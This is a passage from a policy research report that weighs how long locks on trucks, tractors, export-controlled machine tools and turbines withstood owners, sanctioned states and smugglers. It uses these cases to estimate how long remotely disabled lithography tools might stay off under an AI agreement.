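
The agency also estimated that about half of buyers got the software before their truck was more than three years old. Trucks often keep the same engine and much of the same software for several model years, so a bypass for a 2013 truck might have been on sale since 2011. The estimate therefore shows that most buyers did not have to wait long for a product, but it does not show that the locks lasted less than three years or how long the developers had worked on the bypass.

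### Enforcement in 2026

Sellers of this software risked civil penalties and criminal prosecution. At the 2020 rates, a manufacturer or dealer could face a civil penalty of up to $48,192 for each vehicle tampered with, and anyone up to $4,819 for each device sold. EPA had settled more than 70 civil cases, covering over a million devices, in the few years before its count. Prosecutors also brought criminal cases. Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic in Wyoming, served seven months in federal prison before President Trump pardoned him in November 2025.

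On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop criminal cases of this kind. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. The department had adopted defence lawyers' argument that the Act makes it a crime to tamper only with equipment it requires owners to maintain, and that this doesn't include the monitoring software. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed, according to an internal memo that CBS News saw.

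Some violators later received clemency. The law firm Sidley (2026) announced that a court had ended the probation of its client Rudy's Performance Parts early, on March 12, and cancelled the remaining fines. In July, Guillén's *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (2026) reported nine pardons. A further round on December 3 included more Clean Air Act violators, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026).

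Tampering remains illegal. When the policy changed, the administration said it might still seek civil penalties, according to Guillén's *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) warned companies that violations could still be costly.

In July 2026 the EPA also proposed to remove part of the lock itself, by no longer requiring diesel trucks to cut their own power over exhaust-fluid problems (Wicks, *Proposed EPA rule seeks to end DEF deratements*). Environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the power cut is the main thing that makes drivers comply. They calculated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, trucks would emit between 2.4 and 4.3 million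 extra tons of nitrogen oxides by 2055. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

A government that restarted its own lithography tools would not risk prosecution. It could recruit engineers openly, put them in one building with the machines and let them share everything they learned. Private sellers have to be more careful. The EPA found parts of the industry so secretive that their business records did not show what they did. Legal risk probably slows private work and certainly hides some of it, so a state should need less time than a private team of equal skill. It is hard to say how much less, because sellers unlocked more than half a million trucks despite the threat of fines and prison.

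### What US law allows an owner to do

Farm equipment falls under a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to break the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including the software in a tractor. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and these have gradually given owners more freedom to repair their machines. The 2015 exemption covered land vehicles, including "mechanized agricultural" vehicles by name, and let an owner bypass the lock where necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify the machine. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the condition that owners do the work themselves, which allowed independent mechanics to do it, and later rounds renewed the permission.

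These exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock. The same statute separately bans making or supplying tools to do it, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban. A farmer may therefore be allowed to unlock a tractor, but nobody is allowed to sell the farmer the software needed. Most farmers are no better off as a result, since few can write the software themselves. Koebler considered it an open question whether the 2015 exemption covered downloading a cracked program. The exemptions also do not cover factory machinery in general. Repair advocates asked for an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment in the 2024 round, but the Librarian granted one only for the kind of food-preparation machines found in shops and restaurants.

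Deere also restricted owners by contract. In October 2016, around the time the first exemption took effect, it began requiring farmers to accept a licence agreement that forbade nearly all repair and modification of the software-controlled parts. To enforce the agreement, Deere would have to sue its own customers for breach of contract.

### The memorandum and the state laws

When Koebler wrote in 2017, Nebraska and seven other states were considering bills that would require manufacturers to share repair tools. Deere opposed the bills. In January 2023 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation, promising farmers and independent shops access to manuals, diagnostic tools and software on fair and reasonable terms. Deere did not have to reveal trade secrets or let anyone override safety features, emissions controls or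 power settings. In return, the Federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support repair legislation that went further. Deere could withdraw if such a law passed.

The memorandum was voluntary, and no regulator could enforce it. Three months later Colorado passed the first state law on repairing farm equipment, which took effect in January 2024. It requires manufacturers to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, software, tools and documentation, again with exceptions for safety and emissions. Other states have passed repair laws for cars or consumer electronics, and several of those laws exclude farm machinery.

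### Deere's arguments and the replies

Deere distinguishes between repairing a machine and changing its software. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* says the company does not support customers who modify embedded software, because of risks to safe operation, emissions compliance, engine performance, data security, warranties and resale value. The company points to its published manuals and to a customer version of its diagnostic tool, which it has sold directly since May 2022. In 2017, it told Koebler that its customers had no repair problems. Gay Gordon-Byrne, who heads the trade group Repair.org, replied that members had tried to buy the diagnostics Deere referred to and that the company had turned them away.

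The safety argument is reasonable when applied to modification, because somebody who rewrites the software that controls a tractor's transmission could hurt people. But farmers mostly asked for the ability to install Deere's own approved software after fitting a new part, and the dealers' program does not let its user alter those files.

Deere has better evidence on emissions, because the EPA's count shows that many owners tamper with emissions controls when they can change an engine's software. Allen Schaeffer, who heads an association of diesel manufacturers and fuel producers, attached that count to his testimony on a Maryland repair bill (Schaeffer, 2023). However, those owners used products from independent sellers rather than manufacturers' repair tools, and did so while the manufacturers' locks were in place. The EPA lists the cost and time of maintaining the controls among the reasons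 people remove them, so cheaper repairs might leave some owners with less reason to tamper.

Whether the locks improve data security is harder to settle. The flaws that Sick Codes and others found in 2021 show that an intruder could do real harm through farm equipment, and a wider choice of repairers means more people have powerful tools. But a lock can also make a customer's tractor less secure, because a mechanic who cannot buy the genuine program may install one from an anonymous forum user, with no way to know what else it contains.

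### How the lawsuits ended

Farmers sued Deere in 2022, accusing it of monopolising repairs, and courts combined their cases into one class action in Illinois. The FTC and five states brought their own suit in January 2025, and the judge rejected Deere's attempt to end it before trial. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, the judge did not require the government to fit its theory into an established category of antitrust violation at that stage.

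The farmers settled first, in April 2026, when Deere agreed to pay $99 million and to provide the digital tools for maintaining, diagnosing and repairing its large equipment for ten years, without admitting wrongdoing (Farm Policy News, *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*, 2026). The money is for people who paid Deere's dealers for such repairs from January 2018 onwards. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that the payment covers between 26 and 53 percent of the estimated overcharge, compared with a typical 5 to 15 percent. If those percentages refer to the whole fund, farmers had overpaid by between $190 million and $380 million, which helps explain why a black market had customers.

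Two days after news of that deal, a judge asked whether it had made the government's suit pointless, as Koenig (2026) reported in *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*. The suit continued until July 8, when Deere settled it too. According to the FTC, Deere must share its dealers' repair functions for ten years. These include reading and clearing fault codes, pairing new electronic parts with the machine, and restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also share any new repair function once more than half its US dealers have it. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) adds that Deere will pay $1 million.

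Both settlements need a court's approval. The judge gave the farmers' deal preliminary approval on May 18, according to Paul, Weiss. The government's settlement becomes binding only when the judge signs it, and in July the FTC still listed the case as pending. On September 9, Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide for farmers, still described a "proposed" repair settlement. Lipton's *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (2026) reports that some repair advocates welcomed the FTC's terms but asked why the administration had not gone to trial. The dispute has also spread to construction equipment, over which a Chicago landscaping contractor filed a similar suit against Deere in April, according to Farm Policy News.

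If Deere complies, the dealer-authentication lock will stop mattering for most repairs without anyone having cracked it. The farmers' settlement came four years after their first complaint, and the last repair functions are due nearly two years after the FTC sued. Farmers with crops in the field could not wait that long and bought cracked software. Access has also been slow to change repair habits. Tsai quotes a September 2026 *Wired* article that put Deere's newer self-repair service at about a thousand users a day.

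A country with disabled lithography tools could not count on the kind of pressure that courts and regulators in Deere's home country put on the company, because the scanner vendor would answer to the governments that had wanted the tools off. Those governments could still order the tools back on as part of a bargain, and the departing country would have reasons to seek one. It might offer to return to the agreement, or threaten to withhold something the others needed. If negotiators reached a deal before engineers broke the lock, an estimate based only on the engineers' work would overstate how long the outage lasts.

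## Relocation locks on export-controlled machine tools

Any order to disable lithography tools would come from governments, and the vendor's opponent would be another state. Japanese makers of machine tools, which cut metal parts, have faced state weapons programmes for more than twenty years. To keep their products out of nuclear and missile work, they fit relocation detectors, which stop a machine after a move until the maker supplies a new code. The makers expected these locks to reduce their sales, whereas Deere's locks brought repair business to its dealers.

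### Why governments control machine tools

On a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a program moves the cutter and the metal, so every part comes out nearly the same. According to IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped*, an article by Russian investigative journalists, a skilled machinist used to need 10 to 15 years of training, while a CNC operator needs about one. Weapons makers value the uniformity even more than the shorter training. An expert in Defense News' *Long-sought manufacturing gains are boosting North Korea arms buildup* (2025) said that a missile can blow up because one bolt is slightly too small.

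Simple machine tools move the cutter along two or three axes. A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the cutter or the part, so it can cut a curved shape such as a propeller blade without anyone clamping the metal again. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) lists what such a machine could make for a weapons programme: parts for ballistic missiles and for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and the hemispheres of fissile material in a basic nuclear bomb. Car factories buy the same machines, so governments license exports case by case instead of banning them.

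Toshiba Machine sold multi-axis milling machines to the Soviet Union in 1982, in breach of Cold War export controls. The Soviet Union was then reportedly able to mass-produce much better submarine propellers. When the sale came to light in 1987, Japan rewrote its export law, as Lieggi and Toki recount in *The Mitutoyo Case*. The reforms also created the quasi-governmental centre now called CISTEC, which works with industry on export control. Its committees later lobbied over relocation detectors.

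The programs that run the machines are much easier to smuggle than the machines. In mid-2008 the New York Times reported that the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had allegedly been selling detailed machining codes for parts of a nuclear weapon. Vernyi, in *Machine Tools as WMDs*, pointed out that a buyer of such codes would still need an advanced machine that could meet their tolerances.

### How the detectors came in

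A government grants an export licence once, before the machine leaves the country, but the owner can resell it years later. Vernyi, in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, imagined a dealer acting for a client in Iran who offers an honest factory owner in Eastern Europe 25 percent more than the machine cost, no questions asked. If the owner accepted, the maker would never learn of the sale.

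Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, which sells Citizen's small lathes, began fitting relocation detectors in 2001 to machines bound for Asia, and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007. American Machinist reported that Yamazaki Mazak announced in December 2007 that it was also fitting them to all its new machines, without exception. Mazak described its programme as the first aimed at export violations, but Marubeni's earlier dates contradict that. Mazak's president, Tomohisa Yamazaki, had started the programme himself. The head of its US company accepted that some buyers might be reluctant or might worry about resale value.

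In a 2007 notice, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses Japan's exports, had already praised the makers who were adopting relocation detectors, according to CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a request for incentives for such detectors.

METI's first measure was an incentive. The foreign buyer of a controlled machine must sign a pledge not to use it for weapons of mass destruction, and at that time the pledge also required the buyer to get the exporter's consent before moving, reselling or re-exporting it. METI's notice of November 20, 2009, *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について（お知らせ）*, relaxed the consent requirement for machines with a detector. Their owners could move them within the same country without the exporter's consent, as long as nobody else acquired ownership or the right to use them.

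In return, the maker had to guarantee that the detector would reliably register a move to another factory, another building on the same site or another floor, and that the machine would then stop working. The maker also had to keep control of the codes and get the exporter's consent before supplying one to an owner. The exporter had to check whether the owner was keeping the promise about weapons. An owner therefore did not have to do paperwork before a move, but could not use the machine afterwards until both the maker and the exporter had agreed.

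METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010) replaced the first notice on October 18, 2010 and extended its terms from one group of machines to the whole machine-tool entry on Japan's control list. Under both notices, the maker must guarantee that the detector will notice a move, but nobody has to test whether a determined owner could defeat it. By contrast, laboratories attack smart cards before certifying them.

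Dealers like to keep machines in stock, but a machine exported for stock has no known user who could sign a pledge. On March 17, 2014, METI announced that it would allow stock sales to one group of destinations only if the machines carried detectors, according to CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a request to reverse the change. This made stock sales to China and India possible for the first time, but it was a new burden for countries where METI had already allowed stock sales without a detector.

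### What the detectors cost

CISTEC's machine-tool subcommittee asked METI to exempt Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. It argued that none of them was developing nuclear weapons, and that Japanese makers already did more to track exported machines than American and European competitors. Companies that answered a CISTEC survey said a detector would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on price. They also complained about the limits on who may enter the code, which forced companies without a local service network to send somebody from Japan.

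The request gives no prices, and the complaint about small lathes is hard to reconcile with the fact that Citizen had fitted the detector as standard on its small lathes for nearly eight years. The complaint about travel is more convincing, but the travel makes the lock harder to cheat. If an owner could type in a code received by email, the maker would know only what the owner told it about the machine's new location.

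*Export Control*, a page on the website of the large German-Japanese machine-tool maker DMG Mori, describes a strict version of the check. Before a machine can start, export control staff register the satellite position of the planned site and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee then measures the position at the site and confirms that the two match. The company says it now equips all its machines with satellite-based relocation devices. It was still "expanding" their installation in August 2024 (DMG Mori, 2024), so full coverage is probably recent, and most of its machines now in use may not have one.

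A lithography tool costs far more than a lathe, so the extra cost would not deter its vendor. The vendor's engineers visit the tool regularly anyway.

### Broken pledges and stopped machines

Owners went on breaking their pledges. CISTEC said METI had justified its 2014 rule by pointing to a steady stream of breaches involving stock machines. CISTEC thought the ministry should punish the dealers responsible and leave the others alone. In an October 2021 request to METI, CISTEC and the machine-tool builders' association said that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of the pledges. Some of these may have been innocent, because an owner broke the older form of pledge just by moving a machine to a new workshop without telling anyone. The request does not include a count of machines that ended up in weapons programmes.

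The two organisations asked METI to stop counting a case as a breach if the detector had tripped and the machine could no longer cut metal. The exporter would submit photographs of the whole machine, the state of the detector and the serial number, and METI would not require corrective measures. They reasoned that a stopped machine poses no security risk because nobody can divert it to weapons work.

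The argument holds as long as the machine stays off. A photograph shows only that it was off when the picture was taken, and the exporter may have no way to visit it afterwards. A locked machine still has its precisely made frame, guideways and spindle, so an owner who cannot unlock the controller can try to replace it. Firms that modernise old machine tools routinely do this with controllers from other suppliers. The machine may then be less accurate than before, because some of its accuracy comes from corrections that its maker measured and stored in the old controller.

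Engineers can also take a stopped machine apart and copy it, which a security assessment would miss if it considered only whether the original machine can run. *How a homemade tool helped North Korea's missile program* (Pearson and Shin, 2017) attributes North Korea's own CNC machines to a mixture of homemade technology and reverse engineering.

For all these reasons, a stopped machine could pose a risk. Apparently no public source in English, Japanese, Chinese or Russian confirms a case of anyone restarting a machine that a motion-triggered detector had stopped. This is only weak evidence that the detectors are hard to bypass, because the trade forums and chat groups where repairers would offer such work are hard to search.

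### The price of disabling a tracker

The closest thing to a report of someone defeating a relocation lock comes from Russia. In a second IStories investigation, published in the first half of 2024, a reporter posed as a customer and called companies that supply or modernise foreign machine tools. One company promised to disable a machine's GPS tracker for between 500,000 and 1 million rubles, then about $5,600 to $11,200. An employee of Dalkos, a machine supplier, said that some extremely rich clients had found specialists who could do the same.

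Dalkos preferred to avoid tracked machines. Its employee told the reporter that when the maker's specification showed location tracking, Dalkos immediately told the customer it could not deliver, because the maker would see that the machine was going to Russia and nobody would be able to activate it.

The reporter did not buy the service, and nobody has described a machine before and after the work. The quoted price would pay a Russian engineer for some months at most, so the company evidently did not expect to do much original research. However, Dalkos was turning away sales worth far more than that. If disabling a tracker had reliably solved the problem, Dalkos could have added the fee to its price. Perhaps enough untracked machines were available. Disabling the tracker also may not have helped with a new machine, because the maker still had to issue the activation key.

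The quote also concerned a tracker, which works differently from the detectors that METI's notices describe.

| Device | What happens after a move | Public evidence of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tracker | The machine keeps running, and the maker can see where it is | A price quote and a supplier's second-hand claim |
| Motion-triggered relocation detector | The machine stops until somebody enters a new code | None confirmed |
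| Satellite-based relocation lock, as at DMG Mori | The machine stays off until an employee has confirmed its position on site | None confirmed |

Blocking a tracker's signal hides a machine that already works. One Polish rail operator similarly kept its trains running by cutting off their position signal. Restarting a machine that has stopped and is waiting for a code requires bypassing the stop itself. Some builders use both vibration and relocation as triggers. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a leaflet from the Japanese builders' association JMTBA, includes a label warning owners that the machine will stop after excessive vibration or a change of location.

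According to the same leaflet, owners should call the supplier before they scrap a machine, evacuate it from a disaster, give it up in a bankruptcy or move it at their own government's request. In the last case, the government could order the owner to hand over the machine but would still need the code.

### False buyers

Dalkos's usual method was to deceive the maker. Its salesman described "fictitious sales" to a company in a neighbouring country. If the maker checked that company's papers and believed them, the company bought the machine with its keys, and Dalkos took it to Russia and activated it there. The salesman claimed that Dalkos had imported equipment and parts worth 4.5 billion rubles (about $50 million) in 2023, which is close to the company's reported revenue of 4.4 billion rubles. Its clients that year included factories that make tanks, drones and air-defence systems.

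The deception continued after delivery. If the machine's computer developed a fault, the factory was to tell Dalkos, which told the intermediary, which then asked the maker for help. A buyer who can keep up the pretence can therefore start the machine and run it for years with the maker's support, which an owner who bypasses the lock does not get.

Makers sometimes lose track of a machine even earlier, when it is sold second-hand. In IStories' first article, a Spanish dealer explained how a used Swiss Schaublin machine came to appear in Russian customs data for March 2023. The dealer had sold it to a Turkish company, which arranged the transport, and the papers named Istanbul as the destination. A working relocation detector would have kept the machine from running wherever it arrived until the buyer persuaded Schaublin to issue a code. The article does not mention whether the machine had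 a detector.

Kamil Galeev, who founded the research group Rhodus, doubted that makers are so easily fooled. He told IStories that many can monitor their machines in real time over the internet, that they often withhold activation keys until after installation, and that most of the time "the company knows everything". He offered no documents in the interview to support this, and the maker Trumpf told IStories that it complied with sanctions but could not take responsibility for what buyers did with its products. If Galeev is right, though, some of the machines in Russia are running because their makers chose not to look closely, and those machines provide little evidence of how hard the locks are to bypass.

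A country whose scanners had been disabled could not buy unlock keys under a false name, because ASML has few customers and would know which machines it had turned off.

The second investigation also covered the software that factories use to design parts and manage production. A reseller in Yekaterinburg said it still had permanent Siemens licences that would work for another 10 to 15 years without updates, and that Siemens could not disable them because the installations had no outside connection. The reseller later told IStories that it had stopped selling Siemens licences in 2022. A seller of software from the French company Dassault admitted that its copies were pirated and said more than ten clients were using them. It had turned to piracy when sanctions interrupted the supply of licence keys. Dassault could withhold keys that its customers needed, but Siemens had no such control over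 permanent licences on isolated networks.

### Machines that arrived before the controls

Russia bought many of its machines legally, so it didn't need to deceive anyone to get them. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service identified about 1,400 Western machine tools at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. Over 80 percent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. This estimate is based on dated videos from inside the plants, leasing contracts and Russian state procurement documents. A separate database of Russian imports from 2017 to 2021 supports it. Germany was the leading European supplier in both the import records and the set of identified machines, accounting for about half of each.

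VSquare, a network of Central European investigative journalists, quotes the Ukrainian services as saying instead that more than 1,400 machines have gone to 170 Russian factories since February 2022. StateWatch's version is more credible because it explains where the dates come from, and some of the footage is much older than the invasion, including a 2017 video of Japanese Okuma machines at the arms maker Kalashnikov. CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, found over 28,000 shipments from 2019 to March 2022 that very likely contained goods with both civilian and military uses, 9,273 of them from Germany.

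However, the 80 percent figure covers only the machines that Ukraine identified, which may not be typical. Russian plants probably published more footage of their workshops before the war than during it, so older machines were easier to find. Russia has also kept importing machine tools. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia imported over 22,000 foreign-made CNC machines* summarises a Ukrainian analysis that put deliveries between January 2023 and July 2024 at more than $4 billion, mostly from makers in China, Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere in Asia. IStories' count for 2023 was only 6.4 billion rubles, roughly $70 million, which Galeev thought was far too low. Because these estimates differ so much, nobody can say what share of the foreign machines in Russian arms plants arrived before 2022.

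A relocation detector does not stop a weapons plant from using a machine that the plant bought new. The maker's technician installs the machine and enters the code, and the detector should not trip while the machine stays in place. Rhodus listed the foreign makers whose machines it had spotted in Russian missile plants, and the list includes Mazak, which has fitted detectors to every new machine since about 2007. This does not mean that anyone defeated a detector, because the machines may be older than that, or Mazak may have issued codes for them when the sales were legal.

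Similarly, a country that left an AI agreement would still have its lithography tools in the buildings where the vendor had approved them, and only the country's intentions would have changed. To stop the country from using them, the vendor would need a way to disable machines that had not moved.

The Ukrainian service found more machines from DMG Mori than from any other maker. The company had a factory in Ulyanovsk, which it says stopped all production after the invasion. In autumn 2023 an internal investigation found that Russian employees had sold 122 Russian-made machines without senior management's permission. DMG Mori said it had identified three buyers, all civilian companies.

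In February 2024 the Russian state took over the Ulyanovsk factory. By that summer it had hired 40 people, and most of the former staff had returned, according to the plant. Russian media reported its first CNC machine in September, about seven months after the takeover. In autumn 2025 the plant reportedly exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models. The new owners had an intact factory, which DMG Mori had carefully preserved, and people who already knew how to run it. The case is an example of how quickly a state can resume production without the vendor when it has both, though StateWatch does not say whether any of the factory's equipment was locked or how good the new machines are. Lithography tools are far harder to make, and ASML's own staff hold much of the expertise.

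Kalashnikov has also expanded its own production of machine tools, from a target of 100 in 2022 to 160 in 2023 and, according to Russian media, an expected 320 in 2024. The effort began after the company reported trouble with the supply and servicing of its foreign equipment.

### Chinese machines with foreign controllers

A buyer can also order the machine from a country that will not enforce the controls. The machine may still depend on foreign parts, because the computer that guides the cutter is the hardest component to make. Most countries rely on a handful of suppliers for it, such as Siemens and Fanuc, according to StateWatch.

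In 2015 Shenyang Machine Tools, then China's largest machine tool maker, supplied at least two six-axis machines to North Korea. *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company’s Illicit Sales to North Korea* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) reports that the machines contained control units and licensed software from a European company, which had sold them on condition that Shenyang would not re-export them to North Korea or other sanctioned states. A European government gathered evidence that Shenyang officials had known the real destination, and it wanted to prosecute, but China refused to cooperate.

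China did investigate on its own. Its investigators traced three machines through several intermediaries to the border city of Dandong, and concluded that the final user was a small tulip trader who had paid in cash. They did not try to find the machines. Albright and Faragasso call the tulip trader explanation absurd, and it is hard to disagree, since the trader had neither a use for a six-axis machine nor anywhere to store one. The European government still could not build a case, and neither the EU nor the United States imposed sanctions on Shenyang.

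Albright and Faragasso do not mention any lock in the control software, only a contractual promise and an export licence. If the controllers had needed their permission renewed periodically, the European supplier could have stopped the machines once it learned where they were. With a permanent licence in place, it could only refuse future sales to Shenyang, which it did at least for a while. Shenyang later made six shipments of machine tools to Russia, worth a total of $415,355, between September 2022 and February 2024.

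North Korea has also obtained European machines. Propaganda photographs from its Chamjin missile factory show a German-made five-axis machine that entered the country despite sanctions, according to Defense News. The manufacturer may never have known about the final sale, and the photographs don't show whether the machine ever had a relocation detector.

### Exporters who cheat

A relocation detector lets the maker stop a machine, so it cannot help when the maker itself breaks the rules. Mitutoyo, the Japanese company that leads the market in precision measuring devices, broke export rules for over a decade. Its devices check the dimensions of finished parts, including uranium centrifuge parts. After Japan's export-control authorities refused it a licence for Iran in 1993, its leaders set up an "export management committee" to find weaknesses in the controls. According to Lieggi and Toki,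 the committee had a program written that made a device appear less accurate than it was, so that customs officers would think it needed no licence. Mitutoyo staff restored the full accuracy after delivery. They named the program COCOM, after the Western body that had run export controls during the Cold War.

Investigators estimated that Mitutoyo exported about 10,000 devices without proper licences. International inspectors exposed the scheme by accident when they found the company's equipment in Libya's abandoned nuclear programme, where Khan's network had delivered it through Malaysia and Dubai. In June 2007 a Tokyo court fined Mitutoyo 45 million yen, about $350,000, and gave four former executives suspended prison sentences. METI banned all the company's exports from Japan for six months and some of them for a further two and a half years.

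Staff at Horkos, a machine-tool maker in Hiroshima, falsified paperwork to describe its machines as less capable models, apparently to avoid the wait for licences. METI put the number of machines at about 650 between 2000 and 2008. Toki and Lieggi (2008) reported more than 200, but they were writing soon after the police raids, and METI's figure reflects a longer investigation. A court fined Horkos 47 million yen and sentenced four people to between one and two years in prison, and METI stopped its exports for five months. Most of the machines probably went to ordinary factories. The investigators worried mainly about those sent to South Korea and China, from where they could have reached North Korea.

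The two cases matter for a lithography lock because the vendor would be turning off its own customers' machines. An employee who thought the order unjust, or had taken a bribe from the country leaving the treaty, could supply a code or leave a machine out of the shutdown. Treaty inspectors would have one advantage over METI in that they would need to watch only one EUV vendor and a few makers of older tools, whereas METI had to follow thousands of exported machines.

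### The machines nobody hears about

These cases don't show how long a relocation lock can withstand attack, because no account records when anyone began attacking one and no success has been confirmed. The buyers were often well-funded state arms makers, yet most of the accounts describe purchases, false papers or copying rather than attempts to break the locks. This doesn't mean the locks were too strong for them, since a factory that can buy a South Korean or Chinese machine next month has little reason to spend half a year trying to unlock a Japanese one. A country with disabled EUV tools couldn't buy replacements elsewhere, so it would have much more reason to put its best engineers on the lock.

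Successful locks also leave little public evidence. An owner who moves a machine illegally and finds that it won't run is unlikely to complain publicly, and a maker that refuses to provide an unlock code has little reason to announce it. Ukrainian analysts identify machines from footage of working factories, where a disabled machine would be hard to recognise and might already have been scrapped. Many of the machines they do find are too old to have a relocation detector or come from makers that did not fit one.

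The 2021 request to METI is indirect evidence that some locks held, since exporters are unlikely to have designed a procedure for photographing tripped machines if they never came across any. At least some owners had apparently moved a machine without permission and left it idle until the exporter found out. These were probably ordinary businesses, for which calling the supplier was easier than bypassing the lock. The makers must know how many codes they have refused and how often their engineers have found a machine running where it should have been locked, but they do not appear to have published either number.

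## Machines cut off in war and under sanctions

Unlike an ordinary business, an army that has stolen a machine can't ask the supplier to unlock it, and neither can a state under sanctions. Russia has been in both positions since it annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and its cases are among the closest examples of a determined state working without the vendor. Nearly everyone who has described those cases had an interest in how they were seen.

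### Harvesters from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. According to *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, soldiers then emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there. They began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and over the next few weeks took everything else, 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went only as far as a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where the harvesters would not start because somebody had locked them remotely.

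Most of this comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for the person's safety, but there is other evidence for the lock. The German broadcaster DW reported that the dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook for two months, and that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, some of whose machines were also stolen, commented that the machines had been locked remotely. It is unclear whether Väderstad meant Deere's harvesters as well as its own equipment. Reichenberger wrote in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* that only some of the 27 machines were disabled. He asked the major manufacturers about them but received no reply before publication.

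The lock seems to have been an anti-theft device that someone activated over a network. The machines evidently still had a connection in Chechnya, because their GPS signals showed them arriving in a village near Grozny. The soldiers might have blocked the stop command if they had expected one, but apparently they didn't think of it. A government planning to leave an AI agreement would have time to consider what its lithography scanners were connected to.

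CNN's contact added that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. Nobody appears to have reported, in English, Russian or Ukrainian, whether they succeeded, and a 2023 Kyiv Post article about the theft didn't give the outcome either. The lack of reports is weak evidence of failure, since the consultants had no reason to publicize a success and few foreign reporters would notice a harvester working on a Chechen farm. CNN published its account in May 2022, so it shows only that the lock had held for some weeks, which may be less time than Dragon Sector needed to start the first Polish train.

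The consultants may already have had Deere's repair program to work with. Cracked copies, many of them from Eastern Europe, had been circulating for at least five years. Russia also still had authorised Deere dealers, whose contracts the company did not renew in November 2022, and the captured dealership may have had laptops with the genuine program on them. The program may not be able to lift an anti-theft lock, though, because a careful designer would have let only the company's own servers do that.

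The contact also pointed out that the thieves could give up on unlocking the harvesters and still earn something by selling them for spare parts. A government that needed chips would get much less out of a dismantled scanner.

Other thieves have kept stealing farm machinery. The Kyiv Post wrote that reports of such thefts in Britain had risen by more than 300 percent in the first half of 2023 compared with the previous year, and that British police believed gangs were smuggling the stolen goods through Eastern Europe to meet Russian demand. Buyers are unlikely to keep paying for machines that won't start, so many of the stolen ones presumably run. But the thieves often took only the satellite-positioning units, and some of the larger machines may have had no remote lock.

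### Siemens turbines in Crimea

After Russia annexed Crimea, the peninsula lost its connection to the Ukrainian grid, which had supplied much of its electricity, and had occasional blackouts. The European Union barred its companies from supplying energy equipment to Crimea. In 2015 Technopromexport, a subsidiary of the Russian state corporation Rostec, bought four gas turbines, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Tavri power station*. Siemens had sold them for a plant at Taman, on the Russian mainland. In the summer of 2017 they turned up in Crimea.

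A gas turbine burns gas to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. Engineers have to commission a new turbine, which means starting it for the first time and adjusting it until it runs safely. Siemens refused to do this for the Crimean turbines. The builders had hired Interavtomatika, a Russian firm in which Siemens held 45.7 percent, to do the work, and Siemens obtained the firm's written promise to stay away from the job.

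Reuters then asked ten industry specialists whether Russia could get the turbines running on its own, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN republished the article in 2017. Reuters could find no Russian company that had ever got a Siemens turbine working without the manufacturer's help. An automatic control system with proprietary Siemens software ran the turbines, and only Siemens or its partners had ever supplied the blades. The specialists expected the work to be difficult, expensive and legally risky, but most of them thought it possible.

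They were right. In late June 2018, about a year after the turbines were discovered, the Russian energy ministry announced a successful test of one of the two units at Simferopol (The Moscow Times, *Russia Test-Fires Sanctions-Busting Crimea Turbine*, 2018). The first units at Simferopol and Sevastopol began supplying electricity in October, 15 months after the discovery (Coynash, *Russia launches Crimean reactors with Siemens gas turbines*, 2018). President Putin opened both stations at full capacity on March 18, 2019, about 20 months after the discovery (The Moscow Times, *Putin, in Crimea for Annexation Anniversary, Launches Power Stations*, 2019).

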